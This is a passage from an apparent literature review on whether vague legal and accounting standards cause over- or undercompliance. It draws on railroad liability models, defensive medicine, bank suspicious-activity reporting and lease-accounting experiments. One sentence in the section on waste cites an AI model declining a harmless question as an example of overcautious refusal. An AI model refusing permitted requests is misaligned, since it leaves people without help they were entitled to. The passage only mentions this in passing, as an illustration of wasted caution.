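The pressure to overcomply comes from the jump in the penalty at the threshold. Suppose the court charges the railroad only for the damage that its shortfall caused. If the threshold is 10 and the railroad spent 9, expected damage is 11.1 instead of 10, and the railroad pays the difference of 1.1 rather than the whole 11.1. Calfee and Craswell call this an incremental damage rule and prove that an uncertain party never overcomplies under it. With the spread still at 1, the railroad's care falls from 11.6 to about 9.1. The vagueness of the standard alone therefore doesn't determine whether the railroad will be too careful or too careless.

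Economists had usually advised doubling the penalty when an offender has a 50% chance of escaping it. Calfee and Craswell found that this works under incremental damages but can go badly wrong when the party pays for all the harm. With a spread of 5, a railroad that spends 10 has a 50% chance of liability, yet doubling its damages would raise its spending to about 14.2. To bring spending down to 10, the court would have to award only about 77% of the harm.

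### When parties take too little care

The bottom row of the table is less realistic than the others. If thresholds have an average of 10 and a spread of 20, 31% of them fall below zero, so a railroad that took no precautions would win almost a third of its cases. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, raised this objection to Calfee and Craswell's simulations. In one of them, undercompliance appears only when the spread is so wide that a party making no effort has a 10.6% chance of success. He argued that lawyers don't normally think of a standard this way, because even if they may not know where the line is, they know that some conduct is certain to fail and some is certain to pass.

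His objection weakens the claim that vagueness by itself makes people reckless. But Calfee and Craswell also note that undercompliance becomes likely whenever little harm remains at the best level of care, because the party then has little to gain by crossing the threshold. Suppose the best spark arresters cost 10 and leave expected damage of only 1, and each further unit of spending removes nearly two-thirds of what is left. With a spread of 2, almost no thresholds fall below zero, yet the railroad still undercomplies slightly, spending about 9.7.

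Departures are much larger when nobody examines most of the conduct. The original railroad, with a spread of 1, still spends about 11.1 if farmers can trace only half of the fires to its engines. If they can trace only one fire in ten, it gives up on satisfying the court and spends about 3.2. Spending drops abruptly, from almost 11 to less than 6, once the chance of being traced falls below roughly one in three. Raskolnikov's simulations show the same kind of collapse, and he expects rational parties to evade the law when the chance of detection falls below about 10%. Two railroads under the same standard may therefore behave in opposite ways because one of them runs through empty country, where fires are less likely to be traced.

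### Legal positions with a percentage attached

Calfee and Craswell assumed a best level of care, so they could say when a party took too much. In many fields nobody knows what that level is. Raskolnikov, a tax scholar at Columbia, gives the example of a company that can sell one of its businesses tax-free if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets. The tax benefit is worth $100 million, but transferring more assets than the company wants to is costly. There is no theory of how many assets such a company ought to transfer. Raskolnikov therefore measures compliance by the probability that the relevant authority would uphold what the party has done, which he calls probabilistic compliance.

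Tax lawyers already talk much like this. A lawyer might tell the company that the threshold for "substantially all" is probably 60% of the assets, very likely between 50% and 70%, and almost certainly between 40% and 80%. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for a transfer of 30%, climbs quickly between 50% and 70%, and flattens out near certainty. The company chooses the transfer that maximizes the expected benefit minus the cost.

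Lawyers express the resulting odds in opinions with standard grades. A "will" opinion means a roughly 85% to 95% chance of success, a "should" opinion 65% to 85%, and "more likely than not" just over 50%. "Substantial authority" means about 30% to 50%, and "reasonable basis" less than that. Clients take these grades seriously. In 2016 a Delaware court allowed the pipeline company Energy Transfer to abandon a $33 billion merger because its law firm had declined to give a "should" opinion on the tax consequences. Public companies usually want at least a "should" opinion when they know the tax authority will look at the deal.

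Raskolnikov reran one of Calfee and Craswell's simulations and added the probability of success at each level of uncertainty. As the spread around a best level of 500 rose from 1 to 100 to 400, the party's chosen conduct moved away from the best level and then back to it. The party's chance of success fell from 100% to 82% to 50%. He found the same pattern in the other scenarios with symmetrical uncertainty, except in nine of the forty, where it did not hold at spreads he considers unrealistic. He acknowledges that these are simulations, and he doesn't offer a general proof.

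Raskolnikov uses the result to argue against regulators who keep the law vague to frighten people. In the railroad example, an official who moved from a known threshold to a spread of 5 would see spending on prevention rise from 10 to 11.3 and might conclude that the vagueness had worked. But the chance that a court would accept the railroad's precautions would have fallen from 100% to 60%, which Raskolnikov regards as weaker compliance. The farmers might disagree, since they would have fewer fires. His measure tracks legal risk, and it shows how well the railroad serves the law's purpose only if the courts' threshold reflects that purpose.

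### How the market for advice changes the odds

The railroad in Calfee and Craswell's example knows how uncertain the law is, but real clients have to ask advisers. Raskolnikov argues that these advisers gradually come to think the law is clearer and more lenient than it is.

Lawyers who work with the same vague term compare notes, settle on a rule of thumb, and come to believe that the law has become clearer, although no court or agency has said anything new. Accountants and securities lawyers, for instance, came to treat misstatements of less than 5% as immaterial, and in 1999 the SEC's staff had to remind them that the law contained no such cutoff. A client who thinks the standard is precise will do just enough to comply. If the standard is still vague, the client is running more risk than it realises.

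The belief that the law is lenient comes from clients' pressure for cheaper answers. Suppose lawyers begin by giving "should" opinions to companies that transfer 80% of their assets. The tax authority challenges none of the first several deals, perhaps because it hasn't had time to look. Lawyers take the silence as approval and start to give "will" opinions at 80% and "should" opinions at 75%. The process then repeats from these lower thresholds. In an illustration Raskolnikov calls extreme, clients act on a threshold of 30% when the actual law still centres on 50%, and their chance of success drops from 91% to 19%.

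He describes this part of his argument as somewhat speculative. It rests on his experience in practice and on conversations with other lawyers, and outsiders can hardly check it because legal advice is confidential. The mechanism is at least plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. It resembles the narrowing of broad tests that McBarnet and Whelan described, except that here only the advisers' understanding of the standard narrows.

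That exception affects whether the drift counts as gaming. A client with an over-optimistic opinion has only taken a bad risk, because the opinion hasn't raised its chance of a favourable ruling. But Raskolnikov assumes that market practice doesn't influence the government's reading of the law, and he accepts that this may not always hold. If officials hesitate to upset an interpretation that hundreds of companies have relied on, the drift is gaming, because the advisers have moved the adjudicator's threshold without improving anyone's conduct.

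Raskolnikov thinks regulators can counter the drift either by clarifying the law or by publicly repeating that it is still unclear. The US Treasury tried several approaches with a tax rule that spares companies a penalty for moving their legal home abroad if they have "substantial business activities" in the new country. The first version of the regulations had a list of factors, examples and a safe harbour. The second kept a list of factors but explained nothing. The third required 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country. Raskolnikov approves of the third version and thinks the second was probably a mistake, but he accepts that a regulator who doesn't know where the line should go ought to leave the standard vague. A fixed 25% threshold is also the kind of rule that planners exploit in Weisbach's account of tax law.

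### Uncertainty that does no harm

Parties face several kinds of uncertainty and mind only some of them. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* distinguishes uncertainty about the law, the facts, detection and the size of the penalty, and examines how each affects a firm that cares only about its average costs.

Their example is an animal feedlot that has to capture enough of its waste to avoid being a "significant" polluter. Suppose it captures 50%, and the regulator is equally likely to require 40% or 60%. Suppose the regulator also concentrates on the worst cases, so that the chance of enforcement equals the shortfall. Half of the time the feedlot falls 10 points short and faces a 10% chance of enforcement, so its overall chance is 5%. If the requirement is instead equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the average requirement is the same, but the feedlot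 falls 20 points short half of the time and its overall chance of enforcement doubles to 10%. The wider margin when the requirement is low doesn't offset this, because a firm that has complied can't be rewarded for complying easily.

The reverse happens when a firm needs advance approval from a cautious regulator who approves only what comfortably exceeds the requirement. If the chance of approval equals the margin by which the feedlot exceeds the requirement, the same increase in uncertainty doubles its chance of approval from 5% to 10%. Uncertainty about detection should not matter to the feedlot, because an inspection rate of either 20% or 40% carries the same average risk as one of either 10% or 50%. An agency that wants to keep firms guessing can therefore burden them less by being vague about its inspection schedule than by being vague about the law.

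If enforcers pursue every violation equally hard and the penalty doesn't grow with the shortfall, more legal uncertainty can make a firm better or worse off. The railroad's costs rose from 12.1 to 14.8 as the spread increased from 1 to 5, then fell slightly to 14.7 at a spread of 20.

Baker and Raskolnikov support their account of targeted enforcement with a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three-quarters said yes. This fits the theory, but a company that wants to plan right up to the limit of what is acceptable has as much reason to want that guidance as one that is afraid of crossing the limit by accident.

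### How a vague standard can fit different people

Uncertainty may even make a simple standard more effective. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci 2024) starts from the fact that taking care is a greater burden for some people than for others, while the law usually sets one level of care for everyone. American negligence law, for example, holds defendants to the care a reasonable person would have taken, with only limited allowance for their own abilities.

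Suppose three railroads face a threshold of 10 units of precaution. A unit costs the first railroad 0.64, the second 1 and the third 1.50. With H(x) = 100/x as before, their best levels of care are 12.5, 10 and about 8.2. If the threshold is known, all three choose 10. The first has no reason to do more, and the third would rather pay for 10 units than be liable for every fire. If the threshold is uncertain, with a spread of 5, they choose about 13.2, 11.3 and 9.3. This brings the first and third closer to their best levels but moves the second further from its own. The combined cost of precautions and fires falls from 61.4 to 60.9, close to the lowest possible total of 60.5.

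Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this the smoothing channel, because uncertainty replaces the sudden drop in liability at the threshold with a gradual slope, and each party can choose its own point on that slope. The result depends heavily on the amount of uncertainty. With a spread of only 1, all three railroads overcomply and the total rises to 62.1.

The paper's other mechanism, the projection channel, works through beliefs. People who don't know what the law expects of an average person tend to judge from their own case. A railroad that finds precautions cheap assumes that others do too, concludes that courts will require a lot, and takes more care. One that finds them expensive concludes that courts will require little, and takes less. Each moves towards the level of care that suits its own costs, although the law holds both to the same standard. The mechanism depends on people not knowing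 that standard, and an adviser who sees hundreds of clients will soon tell them what the courts actually require.

Neither mechanism bears directly on the relocation claim, since nobody in the model tries to sway the court. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci mention related 2018 work by Ederer and colleagues on employees rewarded on several measures of performance. An employee who knows how the measures are weighted can put all his effort into the one that earns the most reward for the least work. If the weights are uncertain, he has to spread his effort, which reduces gaming.

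### Doctors who fear lawsuits

The best-known evidence of overcompliance comes from medicine. American doctors are liable for negligent treatment, and negligence is a standard. A doctor who worries about lawsuits may order a scan that he doesn't expect to help the patient, a practice known as defensive medicine. To measure it, researchers need to compare similar patients whose doctors face different legal risks.

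Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) studied the effects of changes that many American states made to their malpractice laws in the second half of the 1980s. It covered all elderly patients in the public Medicare programme who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. These patients were in hospital with either a new heart attack or new ischaemic heart disease, a milder form of the same illness, so the researchers could compare the effect on more and less severe cases (Hoover Institution, 2005). Where reforms directly reduced the pressure of liability, for example by capping damages, medical spending fell by 5% to 9%, and mortality and medical complications did not change substantially.

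On a $10,000 hospital stay, that would be a saving of $500 to $900 on treatment that apparently did little for the patient. In a follow-up, *Medical Liability, Managed Care, and Defensive Medicine*, Kessler and McClellan (2000) found that for patients with less severe heart disease, the reforms saved less in areas where many people belonged to managed-care plans, which limit what doctors can spend. Those plans had probably already removed some of the defensive treatment.

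States that reform their malpractice laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect spending. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found a comparison that doesn't depend on state politics. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue for negligent treatment at a military hospital, although their family members can. Everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Comparing soldiers directly with their families would be misleading, because soldiers tend to be younger and fitter than many other patients, so the researchers used closures of military hospitals. When a base hospital closes, soldiers nearby have to go to civilian hospitals, where they gain the right to sue. Their families have to switch too, but they already had that right, so changes in the families' treatment show how much of the change in soldiers' treatment comes from switching hospitals.

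Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits lowers inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers said that much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests, and that the effect on total American health spending was limited. Their study of military families and the study of elderly heart patients produced similar numbers despite quite different designs.

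Other comparisons are less clear. Baicker and Chandra (2005), in *Defensive Medicine and Disappearing Doctors?*, concluded that the effects of malpractice liability are more complex than people commonly assume. *The Truth About "Defensive Medicine"*, an advocacy paper on a law firm's website, quotes a Congressional Budget Office finding that health spending per person did not differ significantly between states with and without limits on malpractice claims. But that comparison covers all health care, and the many other differences between states could easily hide a 5% effect on hospital treatment.

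These studies show that doctors take costly precautions against liability under a vague standard, but not that the vagueness causes those precautions. A cap on damages lowers the amount at stake in a lawsuit without making the definition of negligence any clearer, and the soldiers' doctors faced no liability to their patients. To isolate the effect of vagueness, researchers would need to compare doctors' behavior under a precise list of required tests and under a duty of reasonable care, with the same damages in both cases. The list might reduce defensive testing, or it might lead doctors to order every test on it automatically.

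Insurance is probably another part of the explanation. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, NBER's overview of Kessler and McClellan's research, gives it as the reason the liability system leads to poor decisions about care. A patient's health insurer pays for most of an extra scan, so the scan costs the doctor and patient little. In the railroad example, having someone else pay half the cost of prevention would have the same effect as doubling the damages. With a spread of 5, spending on care would rise from 11.3 to 14.2. Insurance may contribute as much as the law does to the overcompliance that researchers observe in hospitals.

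### Banks that report too much

Overcompliance can undermine the purpose of a requirement as well as waste money, as bank reporting shows. In many countries, banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and they face fines if they miss one that turns out to involve laundered money. "Suspicious" is a standard. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the result, naming his model after the boy who cried wolf. A bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and its reports are useful because they pick out a few transactions from a great many. If the fine for a missed case is very high, the bank protects itself by reporting almost everything, and investigators can no longer use its reports to decide where to look.

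Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which ten involve laundering. It reports the fifty it finds most suspicious, including eight of the ten. Investigators have time to examine fifty reports, so they find all eight. The government then raises the fine for failing to report laundering, and the bank reports 500 transactions, including all ten. This lowers the bank's risk of a fine, but if the investigators can't tell the reports apart and still examine only fifty, they will find one case on average.

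Takáts's argument implies that lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report can produce better information. The argument is theoretical and depends on investigators having limited time and no good way to sort the reports. If they could quickly rank all 500, the extra reports might be useful.

### Waste and wanted caution

Small amounts of overcompliance usually cost society very little. The railroad that spends 11.6 instead of 10 raises the total cost of prevention and fires from 20 to only about 20.2, because lower fire losses offset most of the extra spending. The diagnostic tests in the military study look more wasteful, since they brought patients no measurable benefit. A doctor might answer, though, that patients also want things from a test that mortality and complications don't measure, such as reassurance.

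Extra caution can also be what a law's purpose requires. Suppose the fires cause 50% more harm than the courts count, because smoke makes people ill for miles around and nobody can prove where it came from. The true harm is then 150/x, and the best level of care is about 12.2. A railroad that spends 11.6 because it fears a vague standard is still slightly careless, even though the court thinks it overcautious. The law's purpose can likewise require extra caution when a firm could never pay for the worst accident it might cause.

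Waste is clearest when a party avoids an adverse ruling by giving up something useful altogether. A railroad that overspends on spark arresters still runs its trains, but the firm in the lease example that drops an ordinary seven-year rental loses the whole benefit of the machine. Similarly, a customer loses his account when his bank closes it because it finds him too troublesome to assess, and a user gets no answer when an AI model declines a harmless question.

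## Whether people report less aggressively under vague standards

Studies of American doctors could not separate the effect of a vague standard from the effect of the damages for violating it. Accounting researchers can come closer by giving two groups of accountants the same transaction and incentives and changing only the wording of the standard. Most of their experiments measure aggressive reporting, which means choosing the accounting treatment that favours the firm when the facts support it only weakly.

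### Finance chiefs, leases and a duck

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers made financial reporting decisions. Those who applied a vaguer test were less likely to report aggressively than those who applied a more precise one. The group with the vaguer test also agreed with one another more. Critics of standards would not have predicted this agreement, and it supports Braithwaite's view that a broad principle can be more predictable than a rule. The participants were nearly 100 American executives and the transactions were hypothetical leases, according to *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), a summary of the research by the consultancy Brattle.

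*Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, describes two more experiments that support the same conclusion. Psaros and Trotman (2004) asked participants whether a company had to consolidate another business into its accounts, and gave some of them a reason to prefer leaving it out. Marginally more participants left it out under rules than under a vague test.

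Peytcheva (2018) tested the effect outside accounting. Participants used either rule-like or general guidelines to classify a picture that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and they had a financial incentive to answer "rabbit". Peytcheva also changed the frame and magnification to make the picture clearer or more ambiguous. The type of guideline made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people answered "rabbit" under the general guidelines than under the rule-like ones. Fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to explain this difference. Perhaps precise criteria gave people more to cite in support of the answer they wanted.

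Participants in the lease experiments could choose how to classify the lease, but they couldn't game the rule in the most familiar way, by rewriting the lease. Real firms did this when they set their commitments at 89.9%. If participants could have changed the payments, the numerical test would probably have looked worse.

### Having to justify the choice

Agoglia and colleagues explain the restraint by the need to justify a choice to other people. Suppose a lease runs for 74% of an asset's useful life. If the threshold is 75%, the CFO can defend treating the lease as a rental by pointing to the number. If the threshold is "the major part" of the asset's life, he has to persuade an auditor, and perhaps later a regulator, that 74% falls short of it. If he expects to fail, he reports the lease as debt.

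Their data fitted this account. Concerns about second-guessing by regulators and about reporting the economic substance of the lease helped explain the difference between the two groups. But the researchers could randomly assign only the wording, so these concerns may have accompanied the decision without causing it.

An experiment with jurors suggests that the fear is reasonable. Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence (2011), in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, recruited 124 people qualified to serve on juries in a county court. Each read one of four versions of a case in which an auditor's client had applied either a vague or a precise accounting test, and the later loss was moderate or severe. The jurors judged the auditor more harshly when the test was vague, whatever the size of the loss, and hindsight influenced their verdicts.

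Auditors can have this fear of blame even when the client has applied the vague test properly. An auditor who expects blame for a correct judgment has a reason to overcomply by insisting on the most cautious treatment available. The experiment concerns auditors, so it bears on CFOs only if auditors pass the pressure on to them.

The effect of having to justify a choice should also depend on who judges the justification. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, tested this with experienced financial managers who had an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet. Each manager faced either a rule or a vague standard, and an auditor inclined to follow principles, follow rules or please the client. The type of auditor made no difference under the rule, but under the standard, managers were least likely to keep the lease off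 the balance sheet when the auditor was inclined to follow principles. Jamal and Tan conclude that vaguer standards are likely to improve reporting only if auditors also change their outlook.

Agoglia and colleagues found an apparently opposite result when they varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's reporting. A strong committee restrained CFOs under the precise test but made no difference under the vague one. Both results can be right. A stronger committee pushes harder, but CFOs under a vague test may already have been cautious enough to satisfy it. An auditor's outlook, by contrast, determines how "the major part" is interpreted, and a numerical test doesn't require that interpretation.

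Having to justify a decision can bias auditors' judgment. Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, reviews several experiments in which auditors who expected to defend a decision to someone whose preferences they knew searched for evidence, weighed it and wrote their opinions in line with those preferences. In other experiments, auditors who had to justify the accuracy of their decisions documented more relevant information and identified more of what was important. In another, auditors felt that a choice was easier to justify because they had consulted another partner, whether or not they had followed the partner's advice.

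### When pay depends on later years

Hunter and colleagues partly repeated the lease experiment but changed how the company paid its managers. Their participants were 135 senior finance staff, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh, with an average of 18 years' experience. More than half were CFOs. Each played the controller of a company whose earnings were just short of what analysts expected. Treating a certain lease as an ordinary rental would let the company meet the forecast, but recording it as a purchase financed by debt would not.

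The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth. Half of the participants had to record a debt if the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life, and the other half if it covered "the major part". Everyone first had to judge whether the renewal price was such a bargain that the company was almost sure to renew. If so, the eighth year counted. For an asset that lasts ten years, the lease would cover 70% of its life without that year and 80% with it, so the numerical test left room for judgment about the facts.

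The researchers told half of each group that managers received much of their pay in stock they could sell at any time, and the other half that managers had to hold the stock for at least five years. Participants then rated their decision on a scale from 1 (definitely a rental) to 10 (definitely a debt). The average ratings were as follows.

| Test | Managers can sell at any time | Managers must hold for five years or more |
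|---|---|---|
| "The major part" | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 5.6 | 6.4 |

People reported less aggressively under the vague test when they had short-term pay, as in the earlier experiments, but more aggressively when they had long-term pay. Across both kinds of pay, the averages for the two tests were almost identical, at 6.05 and 5.99.

Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers with long-term pay care more about keeping liabilities off the balance sheet for years to come, and worry less about auditors and regulators, who mostly look for attempts to inflate the current year's profit. Both tendencies would make these managers more willing to use the freedom a vague test allows.

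The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. The two tests differ by about 1.3 points in each column, but the published figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.8, so neither difference on its own is clearly distinguishable from chance. The evidence is better that the effect of the wording depends on how managers are paid (p = 0.026). With the vague test, switching to long-term pay lowered the average by 1.8 points.

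The experiment does not support the idea that fear of regulators holds people back. Participants with short-term pay rated their wish to avoid second-guessing by outside watchdogs at an average of 5.4 out of 10 under the vague test and 5.7 under the numerical one. Weaker concern for the economic substance of the lease seems to partly explain the more aggressive reporting. Under the vague test, the rating for this concern fell from 7.7 with short-term pay to 6.6 with long-term pay. Participants reported these motives themselves, after making the decision.

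The apparent effect of vagueness may also reflect a lower threshold. Participants with the vague test said, on average, that "the major part" meant at least 63% of an asset's life. Someone who reads it that way has to record a debt for a lease covering 70% of the asset's life, but the 75% test would not require this. To check whether the lower threshold mattered, Hunter and colleagues, like Agoglia and colleagues, looked separately at people who put the threshold between 70% and 80%. Only 26 of the 67 participants with the vague test did so. The pattern was similar in this smaller sample, but the evidence was weaker, with a p-value just under 0.11.

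### When nobody checks

If people are cautious under vague standards because they expect to answer to someone, they should be less cautious when nobody will check. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, studied such a case with 1,620 Americans recruited online. Each had to move a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. They started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, and participants knew nobody would punish them for breaking it.

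In the basic version, the light went straight from red to green after twelve seconds, and 58% of participants waited for green. In the ambiguous version, it turned yellow after nine seconds and green after twelve, and only 39% waited for green. The share who moved on red didn't change, so the whole difference came from people who left on yellow to save up to three points, or 15 pence.

Some participants also saw how an earlier participant had behaved. Without a yellow light, watching someone leave at nine seconds lowered compliance to 39%, the same level as with the yellow light alone. Seeing someone wait for green raised it only slightly, to 64%. When people saw both the yellow light and the bad example, compliance fell no further than with either one alone. Molleman and colleagues infer that some people comply until they find an excuse and that one excuse is enough, but they note that their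 design can't test this directly because each person took part in only one version.

A second group of 1,606 people rated how appropriate each choice was on a scale from 1 to 4. Leaving at nine seconds scored 1.8 when the light was still red and 2.5 when it was yellow. Ambiguity therefore weakened disapproval as well as compliance.

The task is quite different from applying a vague legal standard. The rule was precise, and a yellow light is plainly not green. The uncertainty was about whether people would treat the rule as applying. Americans also don't normally see yellow between red and green, so some may have been confused. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that vagueness alone makes people careful, and it fits the argument that they need to expect a review.

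Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that legal rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about how other people behaved. The effects of rules and standards differed only in combination with social norms, and a norm of noncompliance had a much larger effect than a norm of compliance. A second study found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest. A firm that hears that its competitors apply a vague lease test loosely may therefore behave quite differently from one that has heard nothing.

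Precise instructions can also help people who have no wish to cheat. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) gave participants either general or detailed instructions for editing a document, and participants did better work with the detailed ones. People need guidance to edit a document, whereas an experienced CFO usually knows what a disguised purchase looks like.

### What auditors remember

CFOs in an experiment make their decision alone, but in a real company an auditor then accepts it or asks for a change. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) studied both stages in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* by surveying 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 occasions on which they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, and said whether they had required the client to adjust its accounts.

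The researchers sorted the attempts in two ways. They called an accounting test precise if it used a number or specifically allowed or prohibited the treatment. They called an attempt structured if the client had changed the timing or nature of a transaction, for example by rewriting a lease to stay under a threshold. In the other attempts, the client relied on a judgment or an estimate, such as a low figure for expected losses.

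| Accounting test | How the client tried | Attempts | Share the auditor made the client adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Structured transaction | 46 | 15% |
| Precise | Judgment or estimate | 156 | 62% |
| Imprecise | Structured transaction | 21 | 33% |
| Imprecise | Judgment or estimate | 292 | 39% |

Clients structured transactions in 23% of the attempts under precise tests and 7% of those under imprecise ones. The relocation claim predicts this difference in the form of gaming. When a test includes a number, redesigning the transaction is a reliable way to pass. Auditors stopped only about one in seven of the clients who did so, and were reluctant to argue that a deal's substance should override its form once the client had met the stated criteria. When the test is vague, restructuring costs money and may not work, so the client argues about the judgment instead.

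A precise test can help either the auditor or the client. If the client hasn't restructured the transaction, the auditor can point to the provision that forbids the treatment, which clients sometimes didn't know about. Under imprecise tests, auditors allowed 61% of the arguments about judgment. Some said the matter was subjective and they couldn't prove the client wrong. Others said the treatment lowered the current year's profit and so seemed conservative or immaterial.

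The survey can't show how much gaming each kind of test produces. Imprecise tests account for 313 of the 515 attempts, but nobody knows how many decisions clients made under each kind, or how many clients considered an aggressive treatment and gave it up. Auditors may also have missed or forgotten transactions that clients structured well. The two kinds of test also cover different subjects, because numerical tests suit leases better than they suit predictions about lawsuits.

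Laboratory work supports the finding that auditors have more difficulty refusing a client under a vague test. Nelson's review describes an experiment by Trompeter (1994) in which audit partners were more likely to allow a client's income-increasing accounting treatment when the relevant test was less precise. In another, by Knapp (1987), audit committee members were less willing to back the auditor in a dispute with management when the issue was a matter of judgment. Gibbins and colleagues (2001) surveyed 93 audit partners and found that unambiguous provisions gave auditors more power in negotiations.

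Vague tests therefore seem to restrain the people who prepare accounts, at least when their pay is short-term, and to weaken the auditors who check them. The restraint may not last, because a CFO who holds back expecting the auditor to object could learn after a few years that the auditor rarely does. None of the experiments follows the same people long enough to find out.

### Reading the words and reading the facts

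Auditors can also interpret a vague phrase to suit a decision they have reasons to prefer. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, tested this with experienced auditors, who had to decide whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated". The answer determined the correct accounting treatment. Some auditors saw a provision under which answering yes justified the aggressive treatment, while others saw a version altered so that yes justified the conservative one.

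The design separates an auditor's belief about the phrase from a wish for a particular result. An auditor who honestly thinks the amount can be reasonably estimated should say so under both provisions, while one who wants to please the client will say yes under one and no under the other.

Hackenbrack and Nelson also varied engagement risk, the danger that a client will expose the auditor to lawsuits or reputational damage. Auditors facing moderate risk allowed the aggressive treatment, while those facing high risk required the conservative one. Both groups interpreted the phrase to support their decision. The vague wording therefore did little to constrain them, and their incentives largely determined how they read it.

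Vague standards need not always favour the client. Nelson concludes from his review that regulators who want accurate or conservative reporting should use tests too imprecise to offer a safe harbour and enforce them vigorously. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, find a similar trade-off in an economic model, where principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce. In both arguments, the case for vague standards depends on enforcement, which is costly for the regulator.

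Replacing a vague phrase with a number doesn't necessarily make reporting less aggressive. In two experiments, Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) gave some professional tax preparers a verbal threshold for how much support a tax position needed, and gave others a stricter, numerical one. Preparers with the verbal threshold used its vagueness to justify aggressive positions. Those with the numerical threshold couldn't do that, so they interpreted the evidence more generously, and their decisions were just as aggressive.

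Suppose a numerical standard requires a 40% chance that a court would accept a deduction. A preparer who first estimates the chance at 30% can reread the precedents, decide that the unfavourable case involved a different sort of business, and arrive at 45%. He has met the standard by changing his estimate, and nobody can easily prove the new estimate wrong.

This is the clearest experimental case of gaming that relocates without decreasing, but it happened when a precise test replaced a vague one, and the relocation claim is about a vague test replacing a precise one. The result suggests that people who want a particular answer will use whatever latitude remains, in the wording of the test or in the facts. A numerical test works best when the facts leave no such latitude, as when a speed camera measures a car's speed directly. A tax preparer has latitude because he estimates the odds he is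 supposed to meet.

In *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives*, Brink, Gooden and Kohli Mishra (2014) paid participants to report aggressively and varied both the precision of the rule and the clarity of the information. When ambiguity was moderate, the effect of each depended on the other. When the information was highly ambiguous, participants reported less in their own interest than they did under moderate ambiguity, which Brink and colleagues attribute to a general dislike of ambiguity. People may therefore use some vagueness as an excuse to report aggressively but become cautious when there is a great deal of it.

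In *Inherent Outcome-Favorable Biases and Mitigating Effects of Principles-Based Standards* (2015), accounting students considered a tax decision with evidence evenly balanced on both sides. They were biased towards the favourable outcome, and the bias grew when the researchers gave them substantially more of this balanced evidence. Broad ethical principles about integrity and advocacy could offset the bias. This is only slight support for vague standards, because the participants were student volunteers and a principle about professional honesty differs from a vague accounting test.

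People also differ in how vague they find the same text. Chambers, Reckers and Whitecotton (2023), in *It's not always black and white*, found that managers who scored higher on narcissism, impulsivity and abstract thinking perceived accounting pronouncements as more ambiguous. According to a summary by the American Accounting Association, this perception helped to explain the link between those traits and self-serving decisions about earnings. A precise rule may therefore restrain such managers less than its drafters expect. Work experience, by contrast, may reduce aggressive reporting. Cianci and Tsakumis (2023), in *Principles-based standards and accountants' financial reporting judgments*, examined this possibility under vague standards and found that conservatism partly explained the recommendations of more experienced accountants.

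### From one decision to a company's accounts

*The standard-setters' toolkit* examined retail and transport companies in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, over a period in which Australia and Britain moved from national to international accounting standards. Neither dropping the numerical tests for leases nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the reporting of leases as debt on the balance sheet. This suggests that vague lease tests restrain companies less than they seem to restrain CFOs in experiments.

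Accountants may have kept the old percentages in mind, as Deloitte expected American firms to do. Auditors may also have accepted arguments in place of the old thresholds. Or there may have been few disguised purchases to begin with, so the standard had little to correct. Only the first two explanations count against standards. The American numerical test had a much more visible effect. Imhoff and Thomas (1988), cited by Hunter and colleagues, found that companies that had relied heavily on leases reported as debt moved sharply towards ordinary rentals after the test was introduced.

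The auditors surveyed let through 49% of all attempts under precise tests and 61% under imprecise ones. At those rates, about 49 attempts would succeed whether a company made 100 under a precise test or 80 under a vague one. As a rough estimate, then, a vague test would have to deter at least a fifth of attempts before it reduced aggressive reporting at all. This assumes that the same auditors would treat the same transactions as the survey suggests, which nobody has tested. The lease experiments don't show how many attempts a vague test deters, because a difference of 1.3 points on a ten-point scale can't be converted into a number of abandoned attempts.

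Most of the experiments also give participants no other way to inflate profits. They measure one decision about one transaction, so a CFO who would report the lease honestly and then inflate profits by another method counts as restrained. The experiment by Hunter and colleagues is a partial exception, because participants could also raise profits by cutting the research budget. Every group cut it by about $1 million on average, and the researchers found no sign that participants switched between cutting research and classifying the lease aggressively, which is modest evidence against this one kind of switching.

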